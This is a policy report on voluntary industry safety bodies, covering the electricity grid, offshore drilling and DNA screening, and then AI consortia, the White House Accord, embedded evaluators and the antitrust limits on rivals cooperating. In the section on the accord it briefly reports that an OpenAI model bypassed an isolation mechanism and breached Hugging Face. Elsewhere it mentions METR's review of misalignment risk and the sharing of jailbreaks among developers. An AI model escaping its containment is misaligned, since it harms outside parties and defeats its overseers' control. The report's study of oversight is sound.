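In February 2021 a winter storm disabled hundreds of power plants in Texas. The grid operator cut off more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, some for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. Texas keeps its grid largely separate from its neighbours', which limits federal control over its electricity market, but the 2005 act's reliability standards apply there too.

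Some of those standards probably helped. They require operators to cut demand when supply falls dangerously short, and the Texas operator did so less than five minutes before the whole grid might have collapsed. But no binding standard required power plants to prepare for the cold. After investigating a smaller failure in Texas in February 2011, FERC and NERC had urged plant owners to protect their equipment from freezing, and NERC then issued voluntary guidelines. In the 2021 storm, freezing caused 44 percent of plant outages in Texas and neighbouring states, and fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, caused another 31 percent.

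NERC began work on a binding standard only after another cold spell caused problems in 2018. FERC approved the first requirements in August 2021, and they took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the first freeze. FERC approved a stricter second version in 2023 but found its exceptions too vague, and did not approve the third until September 2025.

Plant owners had some reason to prefer guidelines, because they would have paid for the insulation and heaters while most of the losses from a blackout fell on other people. But FERC was also partly at fault for the delay, because it could have ordered NERC to write a standard in 2011. Neither body has legal authority to regulate gas wells or to make anyone build more power plants. A binding winter standard would probably have made the disaster smaller but not prevented it.

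### Offshore drilling: a safety centre inside the oil lobby

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The government halted deepwater drilling for about five months, including by companies uninvolved in the accident. Oil companies therefore had a reason to worry about each other's safety, as nuclear operators did. In January 2011 the presidential commission on the spill urged them to create a safety institute modelled on INPO.

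Michael Morris, the chairman of a utility that belonged to INPO, told Claims Journal that such a body would have spread lessons about well pressure and drilling practices long before the accident. The commission found that four months before the explosion, the rig's owner, Transocean, had narrowly avoided a similar blowout in the North Sea. Transocean prepared a presentation and a written warning, but neither reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon. Since the lesson did not spread even within one company, a joint body that only circulated warnings might not have helped, but INPO also checks whether plants act on what they are told.

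The commission did not want the American Petroleum Institute (API) to run the new body. API is the oil industry's main lobby and also writes technical standards, many of which the federal regulator had copied into its own rules. Members therefore had a reason to keep standards weak, because any standard might later become law. The commission concluded that API's standards increasingly reflected what every company would accept rather than best practice. API had also resisted compulsory safety management systems, the formal procedures by which a company identifies and controls its risks.

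API nevertheless created the industry's new body, the Center for Offshore Safety, inside its own organization. The centre shares lessons from accidents, publishes guidance and accredits the firms that audit companies' safety management systems. Federal rules now require operators to have such systems and to hire accredited auditors, so part of the centre's influence comes from the government. Unlike INPO, it does not rate companies in front of each other's chief executives.

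In 2016 the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* repeated the commission's advice. The report suggested making the centre independent of API and requiring every organization that works offshore to join. The industry then had about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors. The centre's director, Charlie Williams, replied in *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2016) that members already accounted for a large share of offshore spending and working hours, and that non-members could use the centre's methods too.

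Williams had a point about size, because the three main companies involved in the Deepwater Horizon accident were all large. But a small contractor can also cause a blowout, and free guidance does not show whether anyone follows it. The centre later changed its fees to attract smaller companies, according to *Safety First, Safety Always*, an industry-written publication from Hart Energy. It consulted API's standards division on the change, which suggests the centre was still not very independent.

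The National Academies reviewed the industry again in 2023. *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking* (World Oil, 2023) reported that most companies had become considerably better at managing the risk of a major accident, but that progress was uneven and left critical gaps. The review also found "little evidence" that companies were working together on safety culture, according to Safety+Health. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by a former federal offshore regulator, credits the centre with strengthening companies' safety management and influencing the industry's culture, but says the centre has not gathered enough data to assess how safe the industry is.

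Even with better data, it would be hard to separate the centre's effect from the government's, because the federal government created a new safety agency and made safety management systems compulsory at about the same time. The commission had wanted to go further by adopting the "safety case" used in the North Sea, in which a company must show that a particular operation is safe. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) notes that American regulators had long used a similar process to approve deepwater projects.

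### DNA synthesis: screening by choice

A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a manufacturer and receive the DNA by post. Someone could use the same service to obtain part of a dangerous virus, so many manufacturers screen the order and the customer. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the industry adopted this screening.

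Seven DNA synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2006, after a newspaper showed that many manufacturers did not screen their orders. They wanted to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. German manufacturers then drafted a code that required human experts to review suspicious orders. In 2009 two large companies, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check. Critics thought it was less effective, and its supporters withdrew it within about two months. That November, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose rules required human review. The cheapest standard did not prevail, perhaps because the dispute was public.

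Members of the consortium compare each order with a shared database of regulated pathogens. If an order matches, an expert decides whether to accept it, investigate the customer further or refuse it. Members also check customers' identities and keep screening records for eight years. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen orders, but the consortium does not require it to be tested again, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). INPO, by contrast, repeatedly inspects its members' plants.

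Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* reported that the five founders claimed about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The much larger consortium of recent years has claimed the same share, according to SynBioBeta. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, infers that about one order in five goes unscreened. This is a rough guess, because some non-members screen their orders and the members' share of capacity may differ from their share of orders.

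Counting companies gives a much lower figure. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known manufacturers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures could be right if the largest companies screen and most small ones do not.

### The cost of screening

Free screening software is available, so most of the cost of screening comes from experts' time. That cost becomes a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. If expert review adds an average of $3 to each order, that is 1 percent of the price of a $300 order but 5 percent if the price falls to $60. A company that does not screen avoids this cost, and it can also deliver faster and ask its customers fewer questions. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem.

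Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue for compulsory screening. Nearly all the manufacturers and scientists they interviewed said the largest cost was uncertainty about how much screening was enough. A clear legal standard would reduce that cost and make rivals bear the remaining costs too. Hovde and colleagues also cite a British analysis that estimated £3.50 in security benefits for each £1 spent. That estimate depends on guesses about how likely a catastrophe is and how much screening lowers the risk, so it is much less certain than the costs.

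Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that compulsory screening could also favour large companies, which can comply more easily. Hovde and colleagues think the danger is small. They argue that four big manufacturers compete fiercely in the bulk market, and that small ones mostly make specialized DNA for customers they know well, so screening is a minor part of their costs. This argument is more convincing about specialists than about a small company trying to enter the bulk market, where prices are lowest.

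### The rules in 2026

The United States issued voluntary guidance on DNA screening in 2010. In 2024 it told federally funded researchers to buy only from manufacturers that said they screened orders. President Trump ordered a stronger replacement in May 2025, and the White House published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test screening systems and suppliers instead of relying on suppliers' claims. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in a laboratory.

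| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Policy of November 2026 | Guidance of October 2024 | Law proposed in December 2025 |
| Who is covered | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and their suppliers | All suppliers and users | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |
| Is it binding? | Yes, as a condition of funding | No | Yes, if adopted |
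| Who checks | Federal testers | Nobody with power to enforce it | Member states, through audits |
| Maximum penalty | Loss of federal funding for up to five years, besides penalties for fraud | None | 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
| Timing | Full force in October 2027 | In use | Adoption expected in 2027 |

A supplier that sells only to private American customers can still ignore the new policy. A later president could revise it, and the federal testing depends on funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the private market, and major American manufacturers have endorsed such legislation.

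### Compulsion, lobbying and outsiders

NERC could punish companies for breaking its rules once those rules became mandatory, but the Texas freeze showed that a necessary rule was missing. A supervising agency therefore needs to demand missing rules as well as approve the ones submitted to it. FERC still can't write a missing rule itself, whereas the agency in Thomas's plan for AI could. Even that power would not have helped Texas if FERC had waited as long to use it as it did to act.

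Utilities mostly leave lobbying to separate trade associations, though they still vote on NERC's standards. The offshore centre belongs to API, a lobby that had opposed stricter rules. DNA manufacturers also lobby, but many want screening to become compulsory. They already pay to screen, so a law would mainly raise their competitors' costs, whereas stricter offshore rules would have raised costs for API's own members. What an industry lobbies for may therefore matter as much as whether its safety body is separate from its lobby.

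NERC's standards bind companies that are not members. The offshore centre can offer non-members advice, and the DNA consortium has no power over them. But unlike a national regulator, the consortium can admit companies from countries with no screening law. Large Chinese manufacturers such as BGI have joined, according to Mehta and Hopkins. American law can reach other foreign suppliers only through their American customers. A utility can't replace its local grid with one from abroad, but a laboratory can order DNA from another country, and a business can use a foreign AI model even more easily. A compulsory scheme for DNA or AI would therefore have to cover imports, or it would penalize the domestic companies that complied.

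## AI industry bodies in operation

Like the DNA manufacturers, the leading AI developers have founded a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, that has no power over companies that stay out. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023 and promised to identify best practices, support safety research and share information about risks (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). Five days earlier, the White House had obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies, including all four founders. One promise was to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, and creating the Frontier Model Forum was enough to keep it.

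### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta later joined, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists these six companies as its members. Applicants must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company could therefore be almost a year behind the leaders and still qualify.

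According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, applicants must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, and show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. They must also support outside evaluations and help fund the Forum for at least three years. The page describes no inspections or penalties after a company joins, so a member whose safety review never delayed anything would face little risk of action by the Forum. The Forum could presumably expel a member, but it can't fine one or stop it from releasing a model.

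Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024, which the website Siviq reproduces. The return lists four of the five voting directors as independent, which on that form roughly means that the Forum doesn't pay them. All four worked for member companies. The founders had promised an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds, but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only its executive director and a board of members' representatives.

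The Forum collected $2 million in dues that year and spent about half of it, including $202,000 on lawyers. Its revenue rose to $3 million the next year. FINRA expects more than 500 times that revenue in 2026. The Forum needs far less because it doesn't inspect anyone. But if a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, the Forum's revenue would pay for three engineers.

A separate $12 million AI Safety Fund pays for outside research. The Forum's four founders and several philanthropists contributed to it, and the Forum took over its management after the organization that previously managed it announced its own closure in June 2025. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. It supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory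 work with viruses. A joint fund is a sensible way to pay for such a test, because any developer can use it and each company therefore has a reason to let others pay.

Most of the Forum's own publications are advice on managing risk. A March 2025 paper sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a company should publish, those it should share only with trusted experts and those it should keep private. Another, from May 2025, describes the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Later reports cover safeguards, outside assessments and testing for dangerous abilities. Members don't have to follow this advice. If a regulator made it compulsory, members would have a reason to keep future advice undemanding, as happened with the American Petroleum Institute's standards.

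### Sharing information about flaws

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists these as flaws that let someone bypass a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with making weapons. Experts and lawyers from the member companies had spent the previous year working out what the companies could share. Their caution is understandable, since customers can accuse rival companies that cooperate of breaking antitrust law, as chatbot subscribers did in September 2026.

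Members have since exchanged improved safety procedures and collections of "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum has also used the arrangement to prepare guidance on requests that could have innocent or dangerous purposes. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum.

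The update doesn't include the number of flaws members reported or fixed, so it is hard to tell whether the agreement works as well as aviation's pooling of flight data. AI companies share voluntarily, so a member can keep quiet about an embarrassing failure. The agreement also covers only the companies, whereas the FAA takes part in the aviation scheme. In a May 2026 paper, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing, which can include briefing a government agency, from formal incident reporting.

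In September 2026 three members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were planning another body with a larger role, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and they went ahead without it. The reports do not describe how the new body would enforce its standards.

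### The government's consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a much larger group. It announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 and brought together more than 280 organizations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, with a new emphasis on measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. Its members include Anthropic, Amazon, Apple, Boeing and a seed company.

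The consortium has six task groups, including one that drafts standards for testing AI systems and one that writes templates for documenting them. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agency expected in July that the consortium's work would "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that not much had been happening. In October NIST was still inviting new members. By then it wanted their help building a measurement science for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

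Members sign research agreements and contribute expertise, data or models. They may publicly describe their membership only in wording that NIST has approved, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. This rule prevents a company from advertising its membership as a safety certificate. Because the consortium does not involve product evaluations, a member could have a dangerous product that the consortium never examined.

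CAISI, the government's AI safety centre, is responsible for testing frontier models, rather than the consortium. In November 2026 CAISI had no leader, and the White House was drawing it closer, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026). Several of the proposals would have CAISI supervise an industry body, which it would struggle to do in that position.

### The White House Accord

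On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Nvidia and SpaceX are not members of the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign the accord.

The accord fits on one page. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes four commitments:

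1. Each company develops internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check that they behave as intended and stop them from launching cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team manages those controls.
3. An external auditor verifies that the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the team, reads the auditor's reports and makes sure that the company deals with the risks they identify.

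Several of the companies' existing practices already met parts of the accord, but those practices had not always worked. In August, OpenAI disclosed that a model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and then breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor who tests whether controls work could therefore be useful even at a company that already has many controls.

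*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord is legally voluntary, though it mentions possible future laws or regulations. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This is the part of the accord that most resembles a consortium, because each company could otherwise carry out the four commitments alone.

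The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton chairs, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
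| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor can see, and when the audit ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical controls | How soon the full controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict they are |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to get independent directors together to check that the company is keeping its promises | What happens if they find a breach |

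The last item is weaker than the others because the companies said only that they "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for completing an audit, so a company that hires an auditor on time could wait years for a result.

The deadlines also fall in an awkward order, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need the minimum standards they will be audited against. The standards are internal, so one company's could be much easier to meet than another's, and passing an audit would show only that a company had followed its own rules. The promised meetings could solve this if they produced a common standard in time.

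Each company will hire its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. An AI auditor may have a more valuable reputation to protect than Gujarat's auditors did, but the accord's published terms don't require the common fund or the repeat checks that Gujarat's reform included.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already given some outsiders more access than an ordinary audit might provide. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organizations.

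| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within the limits of each agreement |
| Scope | A role that Anthropic compares to a resident bank examiner's | Agreed with each organization |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
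| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks stronger than OpenAI's on access and redaction. "Confidential information" could include most of what an assessor learns inside a company, so a lot depends on how OpenAI uses the term. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of four organizations with different expertise, whereas Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and fewer rights to publish. METR works with both companies and may notice when one lags behind the other, although its duty to protect their secrets could stop it from explaining how.

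Like a bank examiner, an embedded assessor can see how a company works from day to day instead of judging only the finished product. But METR can only publish what it finds, and it needs the company's cooperation to stay. A bank can't ask its examiner to leave, and the examiner reports to an agency that can order the bank to change.

Publishing can still be useful, because an evaluator that depends on a company for access will sometimes criticize it. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR released a review of the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It had also seen examples, withheld from the public version,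 that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, though readers had to take METR's word for what those examples showed.

### Whether companies kept earlier promises

The commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 are a precedent for the accord. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme, then looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 was meeting them.

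OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five companies, which disclosed something, therefore averaged about 54 percent, so even they did not disclose very much.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could protect its model weights very well and score zero because it kept its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves. Another could score well by describing an impressive safety process that its staff ignored. Some promises were vague, so the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them. Some also suited companies that built frontier models better than those that mostly used other companies' models. The study also can't show that the promises changed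 companies' behaviour, since a company might have tested its models anyway.

The low average is still a problem for voluntary schemes. A company's promises give people little reason to trust it if the public can't tell that it kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form others can verify. The deadlines companies agreed to in December 2026 will make it easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor has done a good job.

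A later set of promises shows the same difficulty. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies pledged to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and twelve had done so by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored those frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent, so most could have improved a good deal by copying their rivals. An industry body should be able to close this kind of gap, and half of the twelve companies belonged to the Forum. Some of the criteria may suit a chemical plant better than an AI developer, and a company with a poor framework may still manage risk well. But the results do show that a company could meet the pledge by publishing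 a weak framework.

### What government can do to these bodies

Government has far less control over these bodies than the SEC has over FINRA. No agency approves the Forum's guidance, appoints its directors or hears appeals from its members, and the Forum doesn't need official recognition that an agency could withdraw. NIST has more control over its own consortium, but that control covers research and publicity rather than how companies build or release models.

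| | Government's part | Who checks a company | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | None in its governance | Nobody, after admission | Probably expulsion at worst |
| NIST AI Consortium | Runs it | Nobody | Losing its place in the research |
| White House Accord | Agrees dates with the companies | An auditor the company hires | Embarrassment, and perhaps a law |
| Embedded assessors | None | Private organizations the company admits | A critical report |

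The accord comes closest to public oversight, because officials can at least ask a company why it missed a deadline. But by Bovens's definition, each company's safety team will mainly be accountable to a committee of the company's own board. The task force would need to see the auditors' reports to know whether a company had met the intent of its promises as well as their literal terms. In van Koten's model, a self-regulator that can exaggerate its own strictness has little reason to be strict, and the accord leaves companies in much the same position.

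Short and Toffel's study of industrial sites suggests that voluntary promises work better when regulators keep inspecting. No American agency inspects AI developers in that way, and the accord doesn't create one.

None of these bodies develops frontier models jointly. The Forum's members share information about flaws and pay for tests, and NIST's consortium works on measurement methods. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which had 305 members in October, promotes open standards that let AI agents from different companies work together securely. Rivals can share all of these things while still competing. The South Korean consortia do build models together, but to reduce dependence on foreign AI rather than to make AI safer.

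## What the law allows

In the year to June 2024, about a fifth of the Frontier Model Forum's spending went on lawyers. Rivals who want to cooperate need legal advice because a safety agreement between them can count as a cartel under competition law. Putting a joint body under a public agency can reduce that risk, but in the United States it creates another, because the Constitution limits how much power the government can give a private organization.

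### What rivals may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some of these agreements as illegal "per se", which means a company can't defend them by showing that they did some good. These include agreements among competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as better products. A private plaintiff who wins receives three times its damages, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest cases as crimes.

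Safety is a poor defence for an agreement to compete less. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence without deciding whether the danger was real, because Congress had already chosen competition as the policy. A private agreement to slow AI development would face the same difficulty, since the main argument for it is that competition is dangerous.

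| Agreement | Likely treatment in an American court | What would raise the risk | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety research | Rule of reason | Limits on members' own research | Low |
| Shared incident reports | Rule of reason | Details of prices, costs or release dates | Low |
| Common tests | Rule of reason | A pass mark that shuts out rivals' products | Low if optional, higher if customers insist on a pass |
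| Agreed slowdown | Rule of reason or per se | Binding limits and penalties | High |

Rivals learn little about how a developer will compete from an incident report that describes a way around its model's safeguards, but they learn a good deal if the report adds that the flaw will delay the next model by two months. Madhavi Singh points out in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that the Justice Department considers an exchange of information enough to break the law, even if nobody fixes a price.

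Singh applies this to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Claude Mythos model so they could find and repair flaws in critical software. Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors could secure theirs, and Singh warns that a court might see the arrangement as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders. That seems less likely if Anthropic alone chose the partners, because a single supplier can usually choose its customers. A consortium whose members vote on who receives security information faces more legal risk, and publishing its admission criteria would help.

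Common tests can also exclude competitors. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in its model code. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that competition law applied to this conduct. AI developers who sell access to closed models could face a similar claim if they wrote a test that no freely downloadable model could pass.

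Even joint research on safety can restrain competition. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls. The companies settled the case without admitting the charge. The agreement had removed each company's fear that a rival would develop a better device first.

### What the research statute protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research in two ways. First, courts must judge it under the rule of reason. Second, members who notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement pay only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit. A venture that illegally cost its customers $100 million would owe them $100 million instead of $300 million, plus interest and legal fees. In return, the agencies publish the members'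 names and the venture's aims.

Since 2004 the limit on damages has also covered organizations that write voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures. It does not cover the companies that help write the standards.

The act still allows the government and private plaintiffs to sue. It excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research or how they market their own products. A joint safety laboratory could therefore qualify, but its members' promise to delay their own models would not, even if it were in the same contract.

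Companies can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter," in which the department says whether it would challenge the agreement. Singh suggests that such a review could limit an AI consortium to exchanging information about security risks and set an end date for exclusive access. The department can move quickly, and during the Covid-19 pandemic it approved several joint efforts to supply protective equipment and medicine. But the letter gives only the department's current intentions, so the department can still bring a case later, and private plaintiffs are not bound by it.

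In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies to rely on court decisions and individual letters. The agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, and Singh reports that they asked specifically about emerging technologies and data sharing.

### The slowdown lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so made the subscriptions worth less. The main evidence is that on 12 September, the day Anthropic's Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, the leaders of the other three companies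 publicly endorsed it. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Since 1961 the Supreme Court has let competitors lobby together for laws that would restrict competition. The four companies can therefore jointly ask for a compulsory slowdown, but they may break the law if they carry out the same slowdown by private agreement.

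To win, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement. Executives who praise the same essay on the same day have not necessarily agreed to anything, and Amodei's request that government make talks possible suggests the important talks had not yet happened. But competitors can conspire without meeting. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had each received the same proposal, knew the others had received it too, and went along with it. The plaintiffs must also show that development actually slowed and that this harmed subscribers. The case is still at an early stage. If the companies signed the agreed limits that OpenAI proposed in November, a future plaintiff would find it much easier to prove an agreement.

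### Who can grant an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them through a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

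Guidance is probably enough for incident reports, tests and research, which companies can already share lawfully with some care. It can't do much for an agreement among laboratories to slow down, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what the agencies think. The case for an exemption is therefore stronger for such an agreement than for sharing safety information.

Encouragement from the White House doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law. When oil companies in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices, the Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could have made it legal. The six companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the president's signature gives those meetings no special protection.

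The Defense Production Act offers one possible route. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less restrictive arrangement would not achieve the purpose. Congress mainly wanted the act to help companies produce more in an emergency, so it would not easily suit an agreement to slow development.

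Close public supervision can also exempt conduct from competition law. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members, without giving a reason, to cut their private wires to the dealer's offices. The SEC had no power to review that order. In 1975 the court dismissed a challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC could regulate those and had done so for years. Price fixing is about the worst offence in competition law, but the fixed commissions were lawful because Congress had put a public agency in charge of them. An AI body would get the same exemption only for decisions that its agency had the power to review.

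### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose aim or effect is to restrict competition. It exempts an agreement that improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Even an agreement that aims to restrict competition can in principle qualify, which makes European law a little more flexible than the American per se rule. Joint research between competitors is automatically exempt if it meets certain conditions and their combined market share is no more than 25 percent. The leading AI developers together would probably exceed that share, so they would have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies and risk a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide sales if they were wrong.

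In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had agreed on tank sizes for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and assured each other that none would clean it better than the law required. An AI slowdown would aim to improve safety, but companies that set a common safety level could also be fined for collusion if one of them had been ready to do better.

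### Private bodies with public power

A voluntary body raises no constitutional problem of this kind, because it uses no government power. The problem begins when a law makes companies obey the body. The Washington Examiner piece calls compulsory participation "the constitutional hinge" and notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulator until 1983.

Private parties may help a public agency as long as they work under its authority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces this limit to two cases about coal. The law at issue in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) let the largest producers and their miners negotiate wages and hours that would bind smaller producers. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave companies power over their competitors. Congress then amended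 the law so that boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The court upheld that version in 1940.

A private body can be constitutional even if the agency overseeing it approves everything it proposes. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a system in which a private nonprofit helps calculate how much telephone companies must pay to subsidize service. The Court found it sufficient that the nonprofit's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

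The legality of approval by default is less certain. Some FINRA rules count as approved if the SEC misses its deadline to act, and a challenger could argue that silence is not a decision to approve. An AI statute would be safer from this challenge if rules took effect only after the agency approved them, although an understaffed agency could then delay urgent safety rules for months.

### Horse racing and the expulsion of a broker

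In 2020 Congress authorized a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under FTC oversight. At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the agency replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the arrangement in 2022. Congress then let the FTC cancel, change or add to the rules, using wording from the statute that governs the SEC's oversight of self-regulatory organizations. The Fifth Circuit now accepts the Authority's rulemaking.

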